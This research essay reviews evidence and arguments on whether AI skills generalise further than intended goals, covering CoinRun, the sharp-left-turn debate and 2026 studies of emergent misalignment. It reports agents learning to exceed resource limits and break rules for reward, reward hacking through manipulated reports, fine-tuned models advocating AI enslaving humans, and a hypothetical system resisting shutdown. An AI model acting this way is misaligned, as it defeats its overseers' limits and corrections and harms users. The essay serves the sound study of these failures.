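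It can also be unclear whether the training signal was correct. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues list the case only as a possible example of a model learning the wrong goal from correct feedback.

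Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. All the examples she found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and she found no real-world harm. She adds that it is often hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a capability failure. For example, an image classifier that has learned to treat skin lesions as malignant when there is a ruler in the photograph is good at finding rulers, but a doctor would see it as bad at finding cancer.

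Hadshar is more hopeful about this overlap, arguing that developers are unlikely to deploy a system if a badly wrong goal also makes it bad at its job. This seems right for goals that cause trouble often enough for ordinary testing to reveal them. Developers have less protection against a goal that leads to different behavior from the intended one only in rare situations. The CoinRun agent did well on ordinary levels, so a developer who tested it only on those would have had no reason not to deploy it.

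The experiments also provide little evidence of how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The two they found "in the wild" were InstructGPT and the agent that followed a bad guide around coloured spheres. An answer on the forum LessWrong, in *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, reports that both failed without any effort to make them fail. Shah and colleagues would like someone to measure how often varying a feature that was fixed in training leads to a wrong goal, which would be much more informative than another striking example.

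### What "weakly plausible" means

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It assesses the evidence for eight properties that might contribute to people losing control of AI, including goal misgeneralization, which it rates "weakly plausible".

Three of the authors scored each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Mostly "caution" scores made it "weakly plausible" if the result supported the property and "weakly implausible" if the result went against it. Mostly "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

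A rating of "weakly plausible" therefore means that some evidence supports the property but has serious limitations. The rating isn't a probability, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the risk is unlikely. It also doesn't mean that researchers looked hard for goal misgeneralization and found only a little.

The rating for goal misgeneralization depends on only one of the 19 studies, which scored "caution" on all three questions. That study concerns emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this is goal misgeneralization, since the behaviour may be random or inconsistent. Stricter scoring lowers the rating to "speculative", and more generous scoring does not raise it.

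The doubt seems justified. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats both as cases of models generalising in unintended ways, but the training data for emergent misalignment often consist of things like harmful advice, which is a bad training signal, whereas the CoinRun agent went wrong after a correct one. Uuk and colleagues did not score the game experiments, so the rating should not change anyone's mind about them.

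### Newer results with language models

Later experiments apply the CoinRun design to language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. The reward was correct every time, as in CoinRun, but the model learned to choose answers by their position. The behavior carried over to kinds of questions that were not in its training. The paper calls this an instance of goal misgeneralization in a language model.

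The comparison works well for the cause of the failure, but less well for its danger. "Choose A" is a fixed rule that takes no skill to follow, and by the test from Langosco and colleagues it might look more like a device than an agent. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had to get past new obstacles to reach the wrong place.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that is closer to the worry about safety training. The researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. The models learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested an ordinary user, for example through informal wording or typos. However, the researchers had deliberately built loopholes into the training, so this is partly a case of a flawed reward.

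Neither experiment involves an agent doing a long task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) does test a small language-model agent on customer-records tasks. The agent's error in imitating a safe teacher rises from 16.48 on familiar tasks to 25.94 on new ones, while its error in imitating an unsafe teacher rises only from 15.77 to 16.93. A general loss of skill should have raised both errors substantially, so the agent seems to have had particular trouble carrying the safe behaviour over to new tasks. Imitation error alone can't show whether the agent was competently pursuing some other goal.

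## Arguments over whether skills carry further than goals

The CoinRun experiments showed that an agent can keep its skill and lose the intended goal, but a few designed experiments can't show whether skills or goals usually carry further. People on both sides therefore argue from how training works. Some of their arguments are about current models, and others are about much more capable systems, which might behave differently.

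### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some developer will eventually build a system whose skills extend far beyond its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will prove shallow and fail when it happens.

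He illustrates this with an invented developer called OpenMind. It trains its systems in many games and simulations to follow objectives given in English, to let operators remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training appears to work, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. But its training to accept being shut down fails, because a system can usually do more for its goal by staying switched on.

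Soares argues that growing skill itself undermines an AI's good behaviour. He compares the restraints on that behaviour to errors in arithmetic, which disappear as arithmetic improves. The comparison seems right for a restraint that is only a habit and gets in the way of the system's goals. But it seems wrong for a system that values honesty for its own sake, since better reasoning would give it no grounds to stop being honest.

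Soares's prediction is hard to test on present models. He says that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet say what the thresholds are. A well-behaved model in 2026 is therefore compatible with both his view and the opposite one, and his reasons are easier to check than his conclusion.

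### What the world corrects

In a 2022 essay quoted in *Sharp left turn discourse*, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He thinks that a goal that matched the training but goes wrong elsewhere is not corrected in the same way. Suppose Alice's assistant wrongly believes that a restaurant opens on Mondays. When the booking fails, the assistant has a reason to change its belief, whatever it is trying to achieve. But if it aims to get her into a restaurant when she wants a video call, a successful booking does not reveal the mistake.

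*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the company Goodfire AI, gives a more technical example. Training accidentally teaches a model that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with a 2. When the model later uses logarithms to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and fix it. Flawed ratings might similarly give a model the goal of making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this goal too, but whether it gets rid of it depends on its other goals.

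The argument assumes that the model doesn't already have a strong desire to want what its developers intended. If it had one, it would treat any mismatch between its goals and the intended ones as a mistake to fix, and Alice's complaints would correct its goals much as a failed booking corrects its beliefs. The Goodfire post grants this but points out that developers would first have to instil that desire, cleanly enough for it to outweigh the others. Developers also keep correcting a model's conduct while they train and supervise it, so the argument is strongest for systems that work alone for long periods. It would look much weaker if such systems regularly noticed when they had departed from the developers' wishes and corrected themselves as reliably as they fix faulty code.

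### What training rewards

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. The Goodfire post argues that general skill lowers the loss on almost any task, even one that the developers set up badly. If they meant to train a model on weather data but gave it Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would still learn something useful. A model that learns to deceive its supervisor may also become cleverer by doing so. The intended values, by contrast, lower the loss only where the developers have managed to reward them.

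They can also raise it. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of its time on a maths problem wondering whether the problem is the best use of its effort. A model that cared only about the problem would score slightly better.

Suppose, for illustration, that training contains 100 kinds of task, and careful planning improves the score on all of them. Honesty affects the score on only 10, and on 2 of those the raters mistakenly prefer flattery. A model that plans badly loses points on all 100. An honest model loses points on the 2 where raters prefer flattery, while a model that is honest only when honesty raises its score loses none.

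This doesn't prove that training will produce the flatterer. "Be honest" is a simpler rule than "be honest except where the raters like flattery", and a small advantage in the score may not be enough to teach the exception. The Goodfire post expresses doubt that networks' preference for simple solutions helps values nearly as much as it helps skill. One could test this by teaching a model honesty on a few kinds of task, then training it for a long time on maths and code without rewarding honesty. If its honesty survived in new situations, that would count against the argument.

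The two mistaken kinds of task raise a separate worry, that human approval is a flawed signal. Ngo and colleagues describe a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to the people rating it. They also warn that penalising misbehaviour can reward subtler misbehaviour, because a model that knows how its supervisors work can learn what they miss.

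The claw shows how a system can acquire a wrong goal. It isn't evidence that skill carries further than goals, because the claw had already failed at the task it was training on. A system that has learned to look good will behave well wherever the raters can see clearly, and novelty matters because in some new situations they can't.

Developers can improve a signal once they notice a flaw in it, but noticing the flaw takes human judgement. Optimists can answer that human judgement is unreliable mainly in borderline cases, and that people reliably object to catastrophes. This is a good answer if people understand what a plan would do. If careful investigation overturned a rising share of raters' approvals as models took on harder work, that would support the worry about human judgement, while a Steady or falling share would be encouraging.

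### The analogy with evolution

Soares's main example of skills carrying further than goals is human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for how well they spread their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped spread those genes at the time. When humans became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

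The Goodfire post adds a comparison with a skill that also stopped suiting people's circumstances. A rush of adrenaline helps a person escape from a tiger but makes a maths test harder. People who want to pass the test compensate by trying to stay calm, but they make no similar effort to bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) objects that evolution is a bad analogy for training an AI. The animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning during their lives, and everything they learned is lost when they die. Evolution itself only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits in the next generation.

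In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Steven Byrnes explains why Pope doubts that AI will make a sudden leap. Our ancestors made theirs when they began to pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, which let them build on what earlier generations had learned. Language models already take in human ideas at something like the human rate, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap from AI.

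Byrnes thinks this leaves out most of what makes human knowledge grow. He describes three ingredients: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, nearly two years ago, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree. He expected that a later system would, and allowed that unreleased models might already be approaching that point.

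Evidence could settle this point of disagreement between Pope and Byrnes. Pope's position would be weaker if a system started accumulating knowledge by itself and its abilities rose sharply without further training by its developers. Byrnes's would be weaker if systems did open-ended research of this kind and their abilities still rose only at the usual pace.

Pope's objection seems strong against using human evolution to predict a sudden leap. Humans are a single case, and even that case is disputed, since some writers argue that people still serve evolution's "goal" fairly well. But the objection weakens the arguments about feedback much less, because they don't depend on human evolution. A bad booking would still correct a false belief and leave a wrong goal unchanged, and a gap between skill and goals could open gradually.

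### Why goals might carry further

Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion to Soares in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He started from a conjecture in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers train a "reward model" to predict which outputs people will prefer, then use its scores to train the model that produces the outputs. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains.

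Millidge thinks this holds widely because judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it, even in unfamiliar situations. In AI systems, the part that scores outputs is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger model. He argues that if such a small addition is enough, judging must be relatively simple once the larger model has learned how the world works.

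Uncertainty is also easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. A system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. The same caution doesn't help it achieve anything, because acting well under uncertainty requires knowing which risks to take.

Millidge argues that models learn human values from the same text as their skills. People discuss values constantly, so a model trained to predict what they write picks up an understanding of values almost as a by-product. He finds that language models judge whether a situation is ethical about as well as people do. In 2024, he contrasted this with AI agents' poor performance on long tasks. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the contrast is now weaker evidence.

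These are good reasons to expect that a capable model will know what people want in a new situation, but weaker reasons to expect it to act on that knowledge. Soares anticipates this point. He argues that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands what evolution selected for. Similarly, the assistant that misled Alice about vaccines could have understood that she would rather stay at home.

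Millidge acknowledges part of this gap. He says he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in a system that doesn't plan explicitly. He also warns that a system trained directly against a reward model may find weak points in it, especially when the system is much more powerful than the reward model, which he says is typical of current systems. The small size of reward models therefore supports his argument but is also a reason for concern, since a small reward model may be easy to exploit.

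Two measurements would help test his view. The first is how fast a reward model's accuracy falls in new situations, compared with the skill of the model it trains. If the accuracy falls faster, then contrary to his claim, judging does not generalise further than skill. The second is how often a model does something that it correctly calls wrong when asked. If that happens more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, the model's knowledge of values is carrying over to new situations without controlling what it does there.

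A commenter on *Sharp left turn discourse* suggests how developers might connect an AI's goals to its skills. Genes can specify only crude drives that respond to sensations such as sweetness. Educated adults also have goals framed as concepts, which apply to a wider range of situations than sensations do. If developers could give an AI its goals in natural language, those goals might carry over to new situations better than habits learned from reward. The commenter doesn't expect this to happen by default, and thinks these explicit goals would compete with goals the AI had picked up implicitly in training. The proposal would fail if a system could state its assigned goal correctly in new situations and still pursue something else.

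### When a better model of the world makes things worse

More general training should help if a system fails in an unfamiliar situation because it doesn't understand it. But better predictions can make matters worse if the system scores outcomes wrongly, as the two-part planner from Ngo and colleagues illustrates. PlaNet, a real planner of roughly this kind, generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the scores of those predicted outcomes to refine its plan.

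Suppose Alice's assistant scores a video call at 3, a restaurant visit at 10, and a failed attempt to persuade her to go to the restaurant at 0. It understands people poorly and estimates a 20% chance of persuading her. The restaurant plan therefore has an expected score of 2, so the assistant sets up the call. After more training, it correctly estimates the chance at 70%. The restaurant plan now has an expected score of 7, so the assistant tries to persuade her.

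If the call is worth 8 to Alice, a failed attempt at persuasion is worth 0 and a night out during a pandemic is worth −5, her expected outcome has fallen from 8 to −3.5. The only change was that the assistant's beliefs became more accurate, so its earlier ignorance had been protecting her.

The scores have to stay wrong while the predictions improve. Millidge's argument gives a reason to doubt that they will, because a better understanding of the world includes a better understanding of what Alice wants. This would help only if the assistant's scores depended on her wishes rather than on restaurants. Developers could test which they depend on by increasing a model's general ability without further safety training. If competent pursuit of wrong goals in new situations then fell as fast as incompetent errors did, better understanding would seem to be correcting the scores as well.

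Wider training, a remedy for capability failure, also helps here if it varies the feature that the system has confused with the goal, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

This argument doesn't depend on a sharp left turn and could apply to a modest system today. It is less clear how far it applies to a language model, which has no separate part that scores its plans. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could learn to represent outcomes and plan towards some of them, but they consider how far existing networks do this an open question.

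### How much a system learns on its own

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how closely people supervise the system. The robust motive to be helpful that optimists describe could cover even tasks that nobody knows how to do yet, just as a person can oppose making a dangerous virus without knowing how to make one. When people work alongside a model and understand what it finds, they can also tell it what they think of each new option.

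The pessimists ask whether the motive would survive changes that the system itself brings about. A system with all three of Byrnes's ingredients would keep inventing ideas and things to do, which would keep putting it in unfamiliar situations. People might then depend on it to explain the choices. Byrnes points out that a system has a lot of room to make a plan sound good or bad, so human judgement would offer less protection than Millidge's comparison with checking a proof suggests. He ends up mostly pessimistic about such systems, though he has objections to both camps (Byrnes, 2026, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*).

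Another commenter on his review hopes that gradual progress will let developers fix problems in one generation of models before they train the next. The commenter cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for the first stage of training grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as much computing power, so more computing power alone would improve models only slowly. The commenter accepts that better algorithms could speed up progress. The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores within six months in 2026 suggests that particular abilities can improve quickly.

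Byrnes replies that learning on one's own is a different kind of progress. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He concludes that nobody can settle the dispute by observing today's language models, because they have not yet made the transition to learning on their own.

That seems too strong, although he is right that we can learn little about it from good behaviour under close supervision. An agent that works for days and builds on its own notes would be a weak version of what he describes. Researchers could give such an agent tasks where its own discoveries open up harmful options, and compare its conduct at the start and at the end. If its restraints weakened while its skill held up, that would support Soares and Byrnes. If its restraints held, that would be modest evidence against them, and stronger evidence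 the more the agent had worked out for itself.

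## What agents carry over to new tasks: skill, safe conduct and rule-breaking

Researchers can test part of this dispute without waiting for an agent that makes its own discoveries. They can train an agent on some tasks, give it different ones, and score its work and its conduct separately. Two sets of experiments from 2026 did roughly this, with rather different results. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers taught the agents to be safe.

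### Copying a careful teacher

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* is about agents that learn by copying a teacher. An unsafe teacher only tries to complete the task, while a safe teacher also takes precautions. The researchers trained learners on each kind of teacher, then measured how far the learners' actions differed from their teachers' on familiar and new tasks. The customer-records experiment was the most realistic of their three experiments.

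In this work, "safety" means only that a system stays out of states its designers have banned and copes with disturbances, such as a gust of wind. It doesn't depend on whether the system's goals are good, so a burglar's drone would count as safe if it avoided the banned areas and coped with the wind.

Precautions can be harder to carry over than the skill of doing a task because they depend on the task's details. An unsafe teacher creates a customer account by typing a name and an email address into a form. A safe teacher also has to notice an invalid address, warn the user about it, and tell the user before saving personal information. A slightly different task may need different precautions at different points, even if the typing hardly changes.

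The researchers prove a version of this for a simple kind of control problem. The system's next state depends on its present state x, the controller's action u and a disturbance w:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

A, B and D are fixed matrices. The task is another matrix, Q, which sets the penalty for each departure from the resting state. For every Q, control theory has two optimal controllers, K_unsafe(Q) for random disturbances and K_safe(Q) for the worst disturbances within a set limit.

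A learner that has seen only some values of Q has to guess the right controller for the others, which is easier if similar tasks have similar controllers. The Lipschitz constant measures how far this can fail. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of tasks, between the change in the controller and the change in the task:

Lip(K) = sup ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

With a constant of 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the best controller by at most 0.2. With a constant of 200, the same change could alter the best controller by as much as 20, so a learner might have the best controller for one task and be badly wrong on a very similar one.

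The theorem gives a lower limit for the safe controller's constant, under some technical conditions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

‖A‖ measures how much of the present state persists into the next moment, ‖B‖ measures how strongly the controller's actions affect the system, and R sets the penalty for acting. The number α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, then c = 1/(6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.01, the best safe controller can change at least about 17 times as sharply with the task as the best unsafe one.

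When ‖A‖ is 0.25, however, c is only 0.67, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe controller changes more sharply. The researchers estimated the constants in small simulated systems and found that the safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even where c was below 1 or the technical conditions failed. The very large ratios require a small ‖A‖, which means the system settles down almost at once by itself. The proof caps the unsafe controller's constant at a figure proportional to ‖A‖, so the ratio is large partly because the unsafe problem has become trivial.

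The theorem is about how sharply the right answer changes. The researchers rely on other work to link this to how well a learner copes with new tasks, which their own experiments measure directly. In the table, a lower error means closer imitation, and the units differ between settings.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
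| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe (avoids banned areas) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe (withstands disturbances) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, had to fly to a new target in each task. Its controller was a small neural network, and the banned areas were a fixed set of randomly placed cubes. Skill also carried over poorly here, since the error in copying the unsafe teacher rose 75-fold. The error in copying the safe teachers still ended up six to eight times as high as the error for the unsafe one.

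On new tasks, the safe learner's error was 119 times the unsafe learner's in linear control, but only about 1.5 times in customer records, the one setting with a language model. The gap may be smaller there because the model had already learned something about invalid email addresses and personal data before the experiment, but the experiment can't confirm this.

The customer-records result also has a more ordinary explanation, because the learner may never have been told the safety rules. The researchers made the teacher, GPT-5.2, safe by putting safety requirements in its prompt. The learner, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, received the task, the browser pages and the earlier commands. The paper doesn't list the safety requirements among these inputs, so the learner apparently had to work them out from examples, and a person might do no better that way.

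Distance from a teacher is also an imperfect measure of harm. A learner that warned the user a step earlier than the teacher might increase that distance without doing anything unsafe. The researchers conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, and that developers need a fundamentally different approach. They acknowledge that they studied only imitation, not agents that learn from the results of their own actions.

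### Learning when breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied agents that do learn in this way. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. Its instructions stated the rules in both training and testing. In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own machine and a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the limit, and doing so finishes more real work and earns more reward.

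Shen checked that the agent could complete each of these "conflict tasks" within the rules, and that at least one way of breaking the rules earned more than any permitted strategy. A "profitable violation" is an attempt that breaks a rule and earns more than the best permitted strategy could. Ordinary tasks involved the same work but gave the agent wider permission.

Before training, the model committed profitable violations in 12.5% of its attempts at the outside-service tasks. Shen then trained it on a mixture of tasks, only 25% of them conflict tasks, rewarding it only for work. After 128 updates, the rate was 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts at tasks that were not in the training. On a second kind of task, dividing up resources, the rate reached 83.3%.

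With fewer conflict tasks, the agent learned the habit more slowly, but it still learned it. At an earlier stage, after equal amounts of training, the rate on the outside-service tasks was 18.8% with the 25% mixture and 81.3% with conflict tasks alone. By the time the agent had learned the habit, its work was perfect when it had permission to make the extra requests, so a developer who checked only the quality of its work would have seen only improvement.

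Unlike in the CoinRun agent's failure, the reward here favoured the wrong behaviour. It measured useful work accurately but ignored the rules. In a software-repair task it didn't measure the work either, because it depended on reports that the agent could manipulate. Training on that task led to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The trained agent broke a rule in all 48 attempts, compared with one before training, and its actual repair work on the version with wider permission fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

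To discourage rule-breaking, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule at any point in an attempt. Suppose the best permitted strategy earns 0.70 for the work and the best violation earns 0.90. Without the penalty, the agent earns more by breaking the rule, but the penalty lowers the violation's reward to −0.10. In principle, any penalty above 0.20 would make the permitted strategy the better choice. The agent received no demonstrations of how to comply.

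An agent trained with the penalty from the start completed the outside-service tasks without breaking a rule in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training for work alone. It still used the outside service. In one pair of otherwise identical tasks, it made 9 requests under the tighter limit and 17 under the looser one, where it finished more of the work. It broke no rule in either task.

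### What carried over to unfamiliar work

In a harder test, agents trained only on the two resource tasks had to release a product. After a report showed that the product passed its checks, the owner changed the rules for checking it, and a later review changed the terms of approval. The product was fine, but the agent had to redo the report and get a new approval before publishing. On 32 new tasks, both agents did all of the real work, but the agent trained for work alone handled the report and approval correctly in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1% for the agent trained with the penalty.

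That gap of 36 percentage points overstates what the model learned from the penalty. The untrained model scored 67%. Work-only training lowered that score by about 14 points, while training with the penalty raised it by about 22. The table gives the share of attempts completed without breaking a rule, on this task and on others like it.

| New task | Before training | Trained for work alone | Trained with the penalty |
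|---|---|---|---|
| Product release with changing rules | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Release with changing rules and changing resource permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |
| Changing rules in a warehouse | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Changing rules in financial settlement | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Changing rules in manufacturing | 58% | 35% | 83% |
| Changing rules in public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |

The penalty-trained agent did better than the untrained model in every row, which is good evidence that some safe conduct carried over. But a lot of rule-breaking remained. When the rules and the resource permissions both changed, the agent broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts, even though it did all of the real work every time. Some of these failures may be lapses of skill. For example, a small model that publishes with an out-of-date approval may have lost track of which approval was current.

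The results are weaker when the training and the test have less in common. Shen trained agents only on software repair, then tested them on dividing up resources. In 62 attempts, the untrained model committed 20 profitable violations, the agent trained only to do the work 28, and the agent trained with the penalty 17. Counting unprofitable violations too, the figures are 39, 46 and 39, so penalty training left the agent about as likely to break a rule on the new task as it was before training.

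Training for work alone also slightly reduced the useful work on this new task when the agent had wider permission, from 0.632 to 0.572. A little rule-breaking seems to have carried over without any gain in skill. There were too few attempts to read much into the difference, but it suggests that skill isn't always what carries over best.

The evidence that rule-breaking spreads to very different tasks is thin. In one test on a kind of task left out of training, violations rose from 0 to 2 in 24 attempts, and neither violation was profitable. Shen also found agents using forbidden answer labels in an outside benchmark, but documents this in only two selected runs and gives no rate.

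The penalty was less effective at undoing rule-breaking than at preventing it. Shen took an agent that had already learned to break rules on the outside-service tasks and trained it further with the penalty. It still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for an agent that continued training with the work-only reward. An agent trained with the penalty from the start broke a rule in 4 of 48.

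These results all come from one small model. Shen suspects that more capable models might learn subtler violations, but lacked the computing power to test this.

### Bad conduct from a narrow lesson

The violations Shen measured stayed fairly close to what the agents had practised, but other experiments have found misconduct spreading much further. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The answers did not mention the flaws, and the users had not asked for them.

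The model learned to write insecure code, but its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. This is the emergent misalignment that Uuk and colleagues hesitated to count as goal misgeneralization.

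Betley and colleagues ran controls to find out which part of the training caused the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. A model that secretly gives people flawed code is acting like a malicious assistant, and it seems to pick up more of that character than it needs to write flawed code.

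*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before the model is trained on bad data, and that training on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data uses. Removing activity along these directions during that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding such activity to a model that had received no bad training raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

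Betley and colleagues describe the resulting harm as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that praises Nazis in one answer and gives dangerous medical advice in the next isn't obviously working towards a goal. The finding is therefore better evidence of how conduct spreads than of whether a system will competently pursue a harmful plan.

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which studied training of the kind it uses for its real products. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies that the Anthropic researchers examined. One is further training on good behaviour. The other is inoculation prompting, where developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model can then learn the shortcut without also learning to be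 an assistant that cheats, which is consistent with the control experiment in which users had asked for insecure code.

### Replications and failures to replicate

Other researchers have reproduced the spread in different models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules to teach the narrow task without the wider misalignment, but found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

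The size of the effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the rise that was possible:

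Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.5. Averaged over the behaviours and datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. Four models scored about 0.2, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. When the researchers trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores were close to zero, so the bad answers seem to be responsible rather than the extra training.

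The apparent failure to replicate in Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical cause, because the training method changed the parts of the model that handle attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues don't give a similar explanation for Gemma-4-31B. That model's average score was low, but it still changed substantially on deception, where it scored 0.425.

They also found no clear link with model size. This fits poorly with Betley and colleagues' finding that the effect is strongest in the most capable models, although size and capability are not the same. The two newest of the eight models were the least affected, which is encouraging, but among the other six, newer models were not consistently less affected.

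Some apparent misconduct may be lost skill. Ministral-3-14B had the highest score and also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. A model that has lost factual knowledge will give more false answers without becoming less honest. Lost skill can't explain everything, since Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability and scored only 0.217.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless data about unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that bad training has made a model malicious. Rates of 20% or 40% are harder to explain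 by scoring choices or harmless training data, particularly when the original model scored zero under the same judge.

### Misconduct that depends on the setting

Misconduct can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Betley and colleagues found that it was more common when a question's format resembled the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues studied this effect in models that had received one of the proposed remedies, and their results are less reassuring than they might sound.

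In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers gave three of the questions a theme of fishing or the sea, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so it had not become less skilled in general.

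They found the same with code. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests. When the system prompt resembled the coding data, it gave them 22.3% of the time. A similar weakness remained after training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

Inoculation prompting also stopped the misconduct in ordinary tests, but some remained when prompts resembled the instruction used in training. Less remained when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues still think all three remedies may be worth using, because they often remove the misconduct that appears regardless of the prompt and make the rest less frequent.

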